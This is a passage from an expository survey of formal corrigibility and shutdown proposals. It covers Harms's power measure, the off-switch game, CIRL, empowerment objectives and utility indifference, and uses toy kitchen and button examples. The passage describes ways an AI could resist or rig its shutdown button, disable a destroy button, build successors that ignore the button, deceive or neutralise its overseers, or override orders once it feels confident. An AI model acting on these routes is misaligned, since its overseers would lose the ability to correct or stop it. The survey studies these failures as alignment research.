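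Harms identified a weakness in how the AI handles unclear orders. When several kinds of people could have taken the same action, the AI chooses the outcome with the highest average value among them, weighting each kind by how common it is under Q and how likely it is to act that way. Suppose 60% of diners are like Ana, 20% like Ben and 20% like Cleo, and all are equally likely to say "surprise me". Pizza is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8 on average, cake 4.4 and broccoli 2.8. The AI serves pizza to everyone who says this, even a diner whose face plainly shows that they want cake.

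A wrong dish matters little, but Harms worried about what a more capable AI might do. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so an AI with unclear instructions might accumulate power on behalf of typical values until the principal made their wishes clear. The AI would still have reason to help the principal clarify them, for example by providing a better way to give instructions, because clearer instructions allow a better outcome.

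The reader whose toy problem exposed the error was less concerned. He suggested treating values as fairly short-term goals and replacing Q with a learned estimate of which goals people are likely to have. This would make the AI's guesses more sensible, because the AI would no longer give weight to simple goals that no human has. However, the designers would have to fix the estimate in advance, as Harms did with Q.

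Harms had included the subtracted half so that a score of zero would mean being powerless. Without it, the AI gets credit for any outcome people like, whether or not they influenced it. Suppose the kitchen brings the right dish only 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time, so that obeying orders is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × 0 = 7.6. If everybody rates a stew at 8, the AI scores higher by ignoring orders and serving everyone stew. The original formula gives this policy a score of zero, because the order makes no difference to the meal.

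### Drawing a third set of values

Harms's other repair keeps the subtracted half but changes what the AI sees there. The simulator draws a third set of values, v*, independently of the other two:

power* = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

The first half is the same as before. In the subtracted half, the simulator draws a′ from P(A | x, v′) and d′ from P(D | x, v*, a′). It uses one random set of values to draw the action, another to draw the side channel, and a third to evaluate the outcome.

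The values the AI sees are now unrelated to the action in both halves, so a match no longer suggests that the subtracted half applies. If we again assume that actions fully reveal values, every row with revealed values r contributes an amount proportional to:

r(d) − (average value of d over all N value functions)

This version leaves out the seen values, which Harms believed would keep the AI from gaining anything useful from them. In the kitchen example, the burnt dish now contributes −10 − (−10) = 0 in every row and Ana's pizza contributes 10 − 4.7 = 5.3, so the AI has no reason to ruin everyone's dinner.

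The AI still has a reason to serve a dish that everyone except the orderer would hate. Suppose the menu adds a dish that the orderer rates at 8 and the other two rate at −10. Its average value is (8 − 10 − 10) / 3 = −4, so it contributes 8 − (−4) = 12, more than twice as much as the favourite. It would still score higher than the favourite if the orderer rated it at −1, since −1 − (−7) = 6. The AI would then give up much of what its principal wants in exchange for an outcome that people with other values would detest.

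Only hypothetical diners lose out in the calculation, but the outcome could be a whole world where real people with those other values also live. In 2024, Harms was uneasy about the subtracted half because of outcomes like this. He objected to the repair because it made the formula even more complicated, kept the minus sign and did not seem to capture what power means.

To compare the three versions, give each diner one divisive dish of this kind.

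| Policy | Original measure | First half only | Third set of values | Real worth to the diner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the orderer's favourite | 5.3 | 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Burnt dish if face and order match, otherwise obey | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | −10 |
| Go by the face, disregard the order | 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 10 |
| Serve the orderer's divisive dish | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The last column applies when diners order what they want. Serving the diner's favourite gets the highest score only in the version without the subtracted half.

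A later reviewer of Harms's work proposed halving the subtracted term instead of removing it, and expected this to prevent the AI from ruining the universe but not from accumulating resources for its user. In the kitchen example, halving the term in the original formula does not prevent ruin. When Ana orders pizza, the burnt dish contributes −10 + 30/2 = 5, while pizza contributes 10 − 14/2 = 3. The problem gets worse with more diners because the subtracted total grows. Halving the subtracted term in the third-draw formula does prevent the AI from serving the burnt dish, but the divisive dish still outscores the favourite, 10 to 7.7.

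### Why the arrow "wouldn't typecheck"

Harms described the third draw as an attempt to cut the causal arrow from the human's values to the AI's action. He added in a footnote that nobody can actually cut it, because "it wouldn't typecheck". A type checker checks, before a program runs, that each function will receive the number and kind of inputs it needs.

The first is that a policy chosen without the arrow does not fit the real world. If the designers delete the arrow from Values to Dish, the kitchen's policy is a function of the order alone, and its table has three rows:

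| Order | Dish |
|---|---|
| Pizza | Pizza |
| Cake | Cake |
| Broccoli | Broccoli |

In the real kitchen, the machine receives two inputs, an order and a face. The policy is a function of one input, so it doesn't define an output for a pair. Before anyone can run the policy, they have to specify how to convert the pair into the single input its table takes.

In this kitchen, the designers could add a step that passes on the order and throws away the picture, or they could cover the camera. The table then has the input it needs, and the kitchen follows it exactly. So the mismatch alone does not rule out using a policy chosen without the arrow, but it does mean that the selection model leaves part of the design unspecified. Holtman's designs specify that part.

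For a more capable AI, the same step would be much harder to build, because the AI could learn about the principal's values in many ways, including from their tone, timing and past orders. In discussing his proposal, Harms also considered a private diary that the AI can read and tiny machines that detect a person's innermost desires. A designer who wants to keep only the deliberate action has to decide what counts as part of it. If the wording of an order counts, the AI also receives whatever the wording reveals about the speaker.

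Harms's second claim is that the score does not determine what the AI will do. Suppose the designers build the AI to take both inputs but score it in a model where the camera is always blank. The three rows with a blank picture affect the score. The nine rows with an order and a visible face never come up, so the designers can fill them in any way without changing the score. With four dishes to choose from, 4⁹ = 262,144 tables tie for the highest score. With one of these tables, the AI obeys every order, and with another, it serves the burnt dish whenever the camera shows a face.

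In the deployment world the camera always shows a face, so the kitchen uses only the nine rows that nobody scored. If the designers search through tables, their tie-breaking rule determines what people eat. If they train a neural network, its behaviour depends on how it generalises from blank pictures to real ones. Harms says that we can't know what will actually happen.

Designers can solve the first problem by specifying how real inputs reach the policy. If that step reliably removes the face, it also solves the second problem, because the unscored rows never come up. The second problem remains if the step removes only part of the information, or if the AI was trained to take both inputs and nobody removes either. Harms concluded that designers must teach the AI to ignore the human's values instead of assuming without justification that it can't tell what they are.

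### Deleting the input and feeding it unrelated values

Harms's formulas, both original and repaired, keep the side channel as an input to the policy and fill it with values unrelated to the person whose values are used to judge the outcome. The policy then has two inputs in both the selection model and the deployment world, so the first of his two problems does not arise. The calculation also covers every row of the table, at least while the number of possible values is finite.

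But only the matched rows matter in the deployment world, and they carry little weight. When the simulator draws the seen values and the revealed values independently from N equally likely possibilities, they match in only 1/N of the runs. If we use the formula without the subtracted half, and everyone rates their favourite at 10 and the burnt dish at −10, a policy that serves the burnt dish in matched cases and obeys in all others scores 10 − 20/N.

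| Number of possible value functions | Share of runs that match | Score for always obeying | Score for ruining matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | 9.99998 |
| Continuous range | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The two policies treat real diners in opposite ways however many value functions there are. A perfect maximiser would still choose obedience in the first three rows of the table, since any difference in score is enough. But real training uses a limited number of examples and stops before reaching the exact maximum. With a million possible value functions, 10,000 simulated dinners have only about a 1% chance of including a match.

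If values vary continuously, an exact match has probability zero. The two policies then score the same, so even a perfect maximiser has no reason to prefer the obedient one. Feeding the AI unrelated values therefore brings back the second problem with deletion, that the score does not determine what the AI does in the cases that actually occur.

Because Harms's Q favours simplicity, the simplest value functions match fairly often, but human values are probably not among the simplest. If a particular person's values have a probability of one in a million under Q, the row in which the AI both sees those values and receives an order based on them has a weight of one in a trillion.

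In the original measure, matched cases were never rare, because they made up the whole subtracted half. Adding more possible values made the problem worse, because a match became a more reliable sign that a case belonged to that half. With N value functions, the ruinous policy scores 20 − 20/N, which is 13.3 when N is three and approaches 20 as N grows.

Dropping that half therefore helps even if values are continuous. The original measure rewards an AI for learning to detect a match and respond to it with ruin. The repaired version gives no reward for detecting a match, and following the order without using the face is a simpler rule than comparing the two. Training may well produce the simpler rule, but the score itself would not rule out an AI that compares them and responds to a match with ruin.

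The designers could give matched cases more weight by showing the AI the orderer's values in some of the runs, which would make the face informative again. Suppose diners order their favourite 90% of the time, as before, and the AI sees Ana's face with an order for cake. If the face belongs to the person ordering in half the runs and to a randomly chosen diner in the rest, the order probably came from Ben, so the AI still does best by serving cake. If the face belongs to the person ordering in 95% of the runs, the order is more likely to be a mistake by Ana, so the AI does best by overriding it and serving pizza.

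## Being unable to infer human values and ignoring them

Harms's distinction between ignoring people's values and not knowing them also divides other formal proposals. In some, the AI defers because it doesn't yet know what its principal wants, while in others it responds to the principal's action regardless of how much it knows. The two kinds of AI can behave identically at first but differently as they learn more.

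### Inputs, scores and tables

In the pizza-and-cake kitchen, V is what the diner values, A is the order, and F is the diner's facial expression. The kitchen has a lookup table that gives a dish D(f, a) for each expression f and order a.

- The kitchen is unable to infer the diner's values if its inputs tell it nothing about them that the order doesn't: P(V | F, A) = P(V | A).
- It has no incentive to use the diner's values if seeing them could not raise its score. The best table that takes a face and an order then scores no higher than the best table that takes only an order.
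- It ignores the diner's values if the camera shows them but the dish depends only on the order: D(f, a) = D(f′, a) for every order a and every pair of faces f and f′.

A kitchen can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

| Kitchen | Unable to infer | No incentive to use | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taped-over camera, scored on diners' satisfaction, with a table that follows any face it sees | Yes | No | No |
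| Clear camera, scored on speed, with a table that serves whichever dish the face shows the diner doesn't want | No | Yes | No |
| Clear camera, scored on diners' satisfaction, with a table that follows the slip | No | No | Yes |

The tape leaves the kitchen's incentive in place. Following the slip satisfies only the nine in ten diners who order what they prefer, while following the face would satisfy every diner. A more capable machine with this score would therefore gain by peeling off the tape, and its table already contains the rows that would then take effect.

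The kitchen scored on speed gains nothing from the camera, but it also loses nothing by deliberately serving diners the wrong dish, which arrives as quickly as the right one. The kitchen that follows the slip ignores diners' faces, but if its designers keep training it on diners' satisfaction, that training will push it towards following their faces.

### Removing an input leaves its proxies

Suppose the designers tape over the camera, but the kitchen can still measure how long a diner hesitates before ordering. One order in ten is a mistake. A long pause comes before 80% of the mistaken orders and 10% of the correct ones. After a long pause, the odds of a mistake rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. If the kitchen also detects an independent sign of the same strength, such as a crossed-out word on the slip, the odds rise to 64:9, or about 88%. A kitchen scored on satisfaction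 would then override the order even though it can't see the diner's face.

Researchers working on fair algorithms have met the same problem. One standard, fairness through unawareness, counts an algorithm as fair if it doesn't take a protected attribute, such as race, as an explicit input. In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues gave the example of a car insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who drive no worse than anyone else. The insurer charges that group more even though it never sees anybody's race. Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter test, counterfactual fairness, under which an algorithm is fair if it would have treated a person the same way had their race been different.

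Applied to values, that test would be too strict for a corrigible AI. A diner who had wanted cake would usually have ordered cake, so a kitchen could pass only by disregarding orders as well. Ignoring lets values influence the dish through the order and blocks every other route:

P(D | do(V = v, A = a)) = P(D | do(V = v′, A = a))

If someone changed the diner's values but kept the order fixed, the kitchen would be just as likely to serve each dish as before. This version of the condition covers hesitation and crossed-out words as well as faces, even if the designers haven't thought of them.

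### A robot that doesn't know what the human wants

The best-known proposal that relies on not knowing is the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is trying to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
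- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and waits, a rational human allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

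Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It gains because the human's decision whether to press the switch gives it information about the sign of U. If the human instead pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. The robot therefore treats a human who may know better differently from a lightning strike that may cut its power.

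The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can turn negative if the human makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot that is 99% confident gains 0.1 by deferring to a human who never errs and loses 0.4 by deferring to one who errs 5% of the time. If the robot is at least 50% confident, its gain in this example is 10 × (the robot's chance of being wrong − the human's error rate), so it defers only when it considers itself more likely to be wrong than the human.

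Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model where human mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. They also prove that a robot that is certain of the utility will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

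This robot defers less when it can learn what the human wants without asking. In this example, the robot again starts out 60% confident that the human would like the action, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot also has a camera that correctly detects, 95% of the time, whether the human would like the action. A favourable reading raises the robot's confidence to 0.57 / 0.59, or about 97%. The robot is then less likely to be wrong than the human, so it acts without asking. As a result, the human has no say in 59% of cases, while the robot's average score rises only from 5.5 to about 5.6.

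### When the robot has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to this approach is called fully updated deference. We might tell an uncertain AI that it should let us shut it down because we know something about its ideal target that it doesn't. But the AI would do better to learn everything it can about that target by observing us. After that, it learns nothing new from our instructions and has no further reason to defer to us.

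Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI tries to optimise human preferences and concludes that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but that uncertainty gives people no chance to tell it they don't want the paperclips.

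*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which an AI is unable to infer human values and ignores them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a human's reward function by watching or listening to them. In the simplest game, the human recommends an action, and the AI then chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

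There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the AI value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That value is either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the value of the safe action. The AI is uncertain about θ, as the framework requires, but nothing the human could reveal about θ would change its choice. Even if the human always recommends the right action, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

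Carey then gives the human a shutdown command that becomes available once the AI has set out on the risky course. The faulty AI ignores the command for the same reason. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI sets out on the risky course anyway. This yields 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The hard-coding fails if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the human can't give the command.

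In Carey's view, a shutdown button is for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on as little as possible. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified module working than on the system's whole prior and reward function being right.

In defense of the framework, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may have reason to listen to the human, because it may lack a fact the human has and so choose something the human knows to be disastrous. They also think obedience can be the wrong response. For example, an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, because the car knows roughly what it should do and the child doesn't. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether this selective obedience is a feature,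 as Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017, or a bug, as Carey held.

Milli and colleagues also proposed that the AI check for a faulty model by obeying for a fixed number of steps and then testing whether its model accurately predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that an AI built to detect some kinds of error remains incorrigible with respect to errors it wasn't built to detect.

If the truth is among the possibilities the AI considers, full updating will end with the AI doing what people want. But safety then depends on the model having no serious errors, and Carey thinks a shutdown button should not need that assumption. Carey and Everitt later listed conditions that are together enough for a CIRL agent to shut down whenever it should: the agent knows the human's values from its observations, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything the human has observed, and the human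 never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

Correct values might not keep the human in control either. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an AI that has settled on human welfare as its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected. Destroying humanity would defeat this goal, but neutralising the few people who can override the AI might not. If welfare adds up across people and 1,000 overseers serve a population of 8 billion, even the complete loss of the overseers' welfare reduces the total by one eight-millionth. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how common such settled goals are in real systems, and that the AI would still defer if it were uncertain of its goal and regarded the human as a good enough guide to it.

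### Serving every goal a person might have

An AI could try to leave a person able to get whatever they might want, without estimating what they do want. Harms's measure did this by averaging over the fixed distribution Q. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) follows a similar idea with a different formula. Its robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about people's actual goals, but it does have a model of how a person would behave under each possible goal, where a goal is a set of world states the person might want to bring about.

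A person's power in a given state is:

W = log₂ Σ p(g)^ζ, summed over every possible goal g

Here p(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they had it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable results over uncertain ones, and a natural choice is 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Someone choosing between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, can attain each of the four possible outcomes with probability ½. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two certain outcomes.

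Queen Alice orders her favourite of three dishes 90% of the time. If her servants always obey, her power is log₂(3 × 0.9²), or about 1.28 bits. The clumsy servants give her a 64.5% chance of getting her favourite, which lowers her power to about 0.32 bits. The formula has no subtracted term like the one that ruined Harms's measure, so these servants gain nothing by serving a dish that everybody hates.

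The robot's reward combines the power of everyone affected in a way that protects those who have little. With the recommended settings, no increase in one other person's power can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options. The robot acts to keep this reward high over the long term. Heitzig and Potham have it favour better actions without always taking the best one, because the measure may miss an important aspect of power that full maximisation would damage.

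An AI that doesn't guess anyone's goals still needs a reason to follow instructions. Heitzig and Potham supply one by having the robot assume that people are cautious and plan as if the robot will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The robot can therefore increase people's power by making binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons or promising to respond to certain words in certain ways. A command then has a fixed meaning, and people can use it for whatever goals they have.

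The robot will sometimes ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and whose chance of success is discounted by 1% for each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 0.891. One confirmation raises it to about 0.964, and a second lowers it to about 0.958, so the robot asks once.

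Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small grid. A locked door kept a simulated human from reaching a green square, and the robot didn't know that the square was the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that a robot can be helpful without estimating a goal, though in this grid almost any goal called for opening the door. The experiment included only one simulated human and did not test what the robot would do with a shutdown button.

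### What the averaging loses

The averaging discards whatever the robot could have learned about the particular person. Suppose the robot can stock a kitchen with two dishes out of pizza, cake and broccoli, and the only diner has ordered cake every day for ten years. Each pair of dishes gives the diner 1 bit of power, so the robot has no reason to keep cake. If it could stock three kinds of turnip instead of pizza and cake, it would choose the turnips, because log₂ 3 is greater than log₂ 2.

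This comparison depends on treating the turnips as three goals. If the designers had also listed three kinds of pizza, pizza would have counted for more. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a bad choice of potential goals, or of how finely the model divides the world, could make the robot overestimate how much power people have.

Corrigibility also suffers. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. The robot generally keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose the robot's help if they pressed it. It may also disable the pause button if it considers itself very useful. The 2026 analysis gives the same result for most combinations of how likely the human is to press each button and how much power the robot adds.

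Such a robot treats its own destruction as one possible human goal among many, most of which are easier to attain with its help. A principal who wants to destroy it can't make it give that goal more weight by saying so. The robot therefore fails the requirement to tolerate attempts to turn it off, even though its designers predict that it will often follow orders and ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham list refusing destruction and manipulating people's beliefs about one another among the possible side effects. They are unsure whether to call these undesirable, since the robot would do them only when they increased human power, as the robot measures it.

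Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, where the robot weights possible goals by how likely the person is to have them and updates the weights as it learns. A hypothetical kitchen can either serve only cake, with complete reliability, or offer all three dishes and deliver the right one 90% of the time.

| Weights on pizza, cake and broccoli | Serve only cake | Offer all three at 90% |
|---|---|---|
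| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The entries are weighted averages of p(g)². Equal weights favour giving the diner a choice. Once the kitchen is 98% sure the diner wants cake, it takes the choice away, which is how the fully updated robot behaves.

Averaging over goals also does not guarantee that the robot ignores side channels. In these models, a person's goal influences the rest of the world only through the person's modelled actions. If the designers leave out facial expressions, the model has no side channel, and servants who disregard Alice's orders appear to bring her dishes at random. Her power is then log₂(3 × (⅓)²), or about −1.58 bits. If the model counts expressions among her actions, the same servants bring her whichever dish she wants, and her power is the maximum of 1.58 bits. Under Harms's measure, she has no power in this case. Such a robot can therefore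 have no beliefs about Alice's actual goals and still learn to respond to her face instead of her orders, so being goal-agnostic does not make it ignore her values.

### Rewarding deference directly

A more direct approach is to reward the AI for deferring, whatever it believes about the human's utility. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the AI's utility into five parts, in order of priority:

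1. Deference, which is worth +1 if the AI waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is worth +1 if every statement the AI makes is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises actions that change what the AI could achieve on a range of other objectives.
5. The ordinary task.

Each part has a weight, α₁ to α₅, and the task's value lies between −B and B. The weights decrease down the list, and gaps between them stop lower parts from outvoting higher ones. For deference, the condition is:

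α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

In the off-switch example, B is 10. If α₃, α₄ and α₅ are 22, 21 and 1, then α₁ must exceed 42.5, so we set it to 44. A robot that is 99% confident loses 0.4 on its task by deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time, but it gains 88 on deference. It therefore defers, and would do so even if it were completely certain. Better information about the human's values can't change that decision, because the deference term doesn't include those values.

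Nayebi proves that in a single round of the game, an AI that maximises this utility always waits, whatever each side can observe. If the AI learns the five parts or plans imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failure rises in proportion to those errors. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the AI has learned what counts as deferring. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, because an obedient AI can do harm if the human approves bad actions, and a disobedient one can do good. His design ensures a benefit only if the human orders a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and if shutting down is harmless on average.

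The truthfulness term requires each statement to be true but doesn't constrain which truths the AI reports. An AI that knows what its principal cares about could choose true statements that make approval more likely, and so influence the answer it then waits for. The task term would reward it for doing so.

### Protecting values without acting on them

A commenter on Harms's 2024 post thought the whole approach had a problem because it needed a similarity term, which discourages the AI from changing its principal's values. Corrigibility was supposed to spare designers from having to understand human values, but the commenter asked how anyone could stop an AI from manipulating values that nobody understands. He thought researchers had made essentially no progress on this question in years.

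Harms agreed that an AI following his formula would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them, but he still thought corrigibility avoided the need for a model of those values in advance. The AI has to estimate people's values to calculate the similarity term, so an AI that couldn't infer them couldn't protect them in this way.

Carey and Everitt face a similar difficulty with their algorithm, which ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever shutdown is needed and that shutting down does no harm on average. Both conditions refer to the human's true utility function. They point out that designers who had this function could build an AI to maximise it, and that a corrigible AI was supposed to be safe even if its utility function was wrong. They hope that weaker substitutes will be enough, such as training an AI to explain the consequences of its plans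 or to prefer reversible actions.

The commenter also asked how anyone could collect examples of non-manipulation without a clear idea of what it is, since examples based on a mixture of ideas might leave the result to luck. Harms would start with uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks, train the AI to be passive everywhere else, and relax this gradually. Another reader suggested that each instruction come with an approved amount of influence, so that a request to learn philosophy would permit the ordinary influence of a teacher. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might use the allowance perversely, for example by trading with a propagandist who pays AIs to brainwash their principals.

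Another reader took a corrigible AI to be one that does what its principal wants at the time. Harms asked him to imagine an AI that uses tiny machines to read a person's innermost desires and arranges the world to match. If this AI is confident that it knows better than the person, it won't shut down when told to, because shutting down is a poor way to give them what they want. In the off-switch game's terms, its chance of being wrong has fallen below the human's error rate.

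Harms also described a Monday on which he wishes he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thought a corrigible AI should set the wish aside and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust was unjustified. An AI devoted to what he wanted might make the change. The AI in this example knows all it needs to about his wish, and it is corrigible because it doesn't act on that knowledge without being told to.

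### How far an AI can ignore its principal's values

An AI that ignores its principal's values still needs to know something about values. It needs to know how people generally use words to understand an order, and it may need to estimate this principal's values to avoid changing them. But this estimate must not affect how it responds to a given order.

Even this is too strict if taken literally. Suppose the diner says, "Look at my face and bring me whatever I seem to want." A kitchen that serves the same dish to everyone who says this ignores their values, but it also disobeys them. A workable definition has to let the AI use a side channel when the principal requests it through their action. The AI then has to judge how much the principal has permitted. A diner who says "The usual, please" plainly wants the kitchen to remember past orders, but it is less clear whether one who asks for "something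 nice" has permitted the kitchen to study their face.

The definition also holds the principal's action fixed, so it does not limit how the AI influences that action beforehand. For example, a kitchen could falsely tell a diner who wants cake that the cake is poisoned. If it then served pizza to everyone who ordered pizza, regardless of their facial expressions, it would satisfy the condition exactly.

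## Agents made indifferent to the shutdown button

An AI that ignores its principal's values may still gain by influencing what the principal does. Indifference methods try to remove that gain. An AI is indifferent to a variable if influencing it doesn't improve the AI's own score. In the shutdown problem, that variable is whether the principal presses the button.

Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in 2010, and he and Xavier O'Rourke set out several versions in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). All adjust the AI's reward in fairly simple ways, so designers can apply them to a reward they don't fully understand. The indifference should also persist if the AI becomes far more capable than its designers, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers less as it learns more.

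### A payment that makes up for shutdown

Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, replaces the fixed shutdown reward of the three-step shutdown problem with one that adjusts to the AI's first action. Let U_N score normal operation and U_S score shutdown. If the principal presses the button, the AI receives U_S plus a compensation term:

θ(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

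This is the difference between what the AI expects to score without a press and with one, given its first action a₁.

Suppose normal operation is worth 100, shutdown is worth 1, the principal presses the button half the time, and disabling the button costs 1.

| First action | Plain agent | Compensated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (1 + 99) = 100 |
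| Disable the button | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 − 1 = 99 |

The plain agent disables the button, and the compensated agent leaves it alone. Provoking a press at a cost of 1 would also earn the compensated agent only 99. In general, its expected score is:

P(no press) × E[U_N | no press, a₁] + P(press) × (E[U_S | press, a₁] + θ(a₁)) = E[U_N | no press, a₁]

The AI's expected score no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the AI gains nothing by changing that probability. Once the principal has pressed the button, the AI has already taken its first action, so θ is a constant. The AI can then raise its score only through U_S, so it shuts down.

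Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate a similar correction with a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to adults at the door and later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them. Without a correction, it gives everybody a wristband to serve more drinks. With a corrective reward that cancels what it would gain at the bar from the extra wristbands, the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and it still serves anyone wearing one.

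### Acting as if nobody will press

An agent certain that nobody would press the button would also score each first action by E[U_N | no press, a₁]. The compensated agent knows that the chance of a press is 50%, but it chooses its first action as if the chance were zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and explain it with a coin. An agent convinced that the coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. Another agent knows the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever else happens. It will accept the same bets, even one that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, because losing can't lower its reward. They prove that two such agents behave alike whenever the agent can't influence the event's probability.

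The compensated agent therefore has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and mending it takes 1 point off the agent's score, the agent scores 99 by mending it and 100 by leaving it. It also has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose it could give up 1 point to arrange its work so that an interruption did little damage, raising the value of shutdown from 1 to 50. The plain agent would score 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 50 = 74.5 by preparing, instead of 50.5. The compensated agent would score 99 by preparing, instead of 100, so it doesn't prepare.

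The agent may also build successors that don't respond to the button. Researchers disagreed about this in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth imagined an agent with Holtman's version of the correction choosing between two machines. One keeps making petrol cars even if somebody presses the button, and the other switches to electric cars. Wentworth expected the agent to prefer the first machine. Another commenter thought the agent would be indifferent between them, and pointed out that the agent in Holtman's simulation did not build shutdown-resistant successors when it could.

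The answer depends on what the compensation term compares. Under the formula above, the agent counts the petrol cars each machine would make if nobody pressed the button. The machines tie, so the agent would leave the button out if fitting one took even slightly more resources. If the term instead compensates the agent for what it would have achieved had its own goal never changed, presses still occur in the comparison and the obedient machine still responds to them, so the machine that ignores the button scores higher.

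The corrective reward is also fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete it without expecting to gain or lose anything, though they suggest that a small adjustment might make it more stable.

### Rigging the button

The compensation term conditions on whether a press occurs, which gives the AI another way to manipulate the button. Suppose the AI's project is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, so normal operation is still worth 100 on average. By giving up 1 unit of utility, the AI can build a device that presses the button whenever the project goes badly. The button then stays up only if the project has gone well, and E[U_N | no press, a₁] rises from 100 to 149. The AI is now compensated for every bad outcome, because each one coincides with a press, even though the device hasn't improved the project.

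A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* recalled that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found this problem and that it made the button an "outcome pump". The remedy is to intervene on the button instead of conditioning on it. If an intervention holds the button up in every run of the simulator, the device can't filter out the bad outcomes, and normal operation is worth 99 with the device and 100 without it.

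The causal version of indifference scores the AI under two interventions:

score = q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]

Here q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. With q at ½, the AI scores 50.5 for carrying on as before and 74.5 for preparing for shutdown, so it prepares. The interventions set the button's state whatever the AI does, so it gains nothing by disabling the button or provoking a press, and it still has no incentive to mend a loose wire. As q approaches 1, the AI gives less weight to shutdown and behaves more like the original compensated agent.

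### Taylor's two problems

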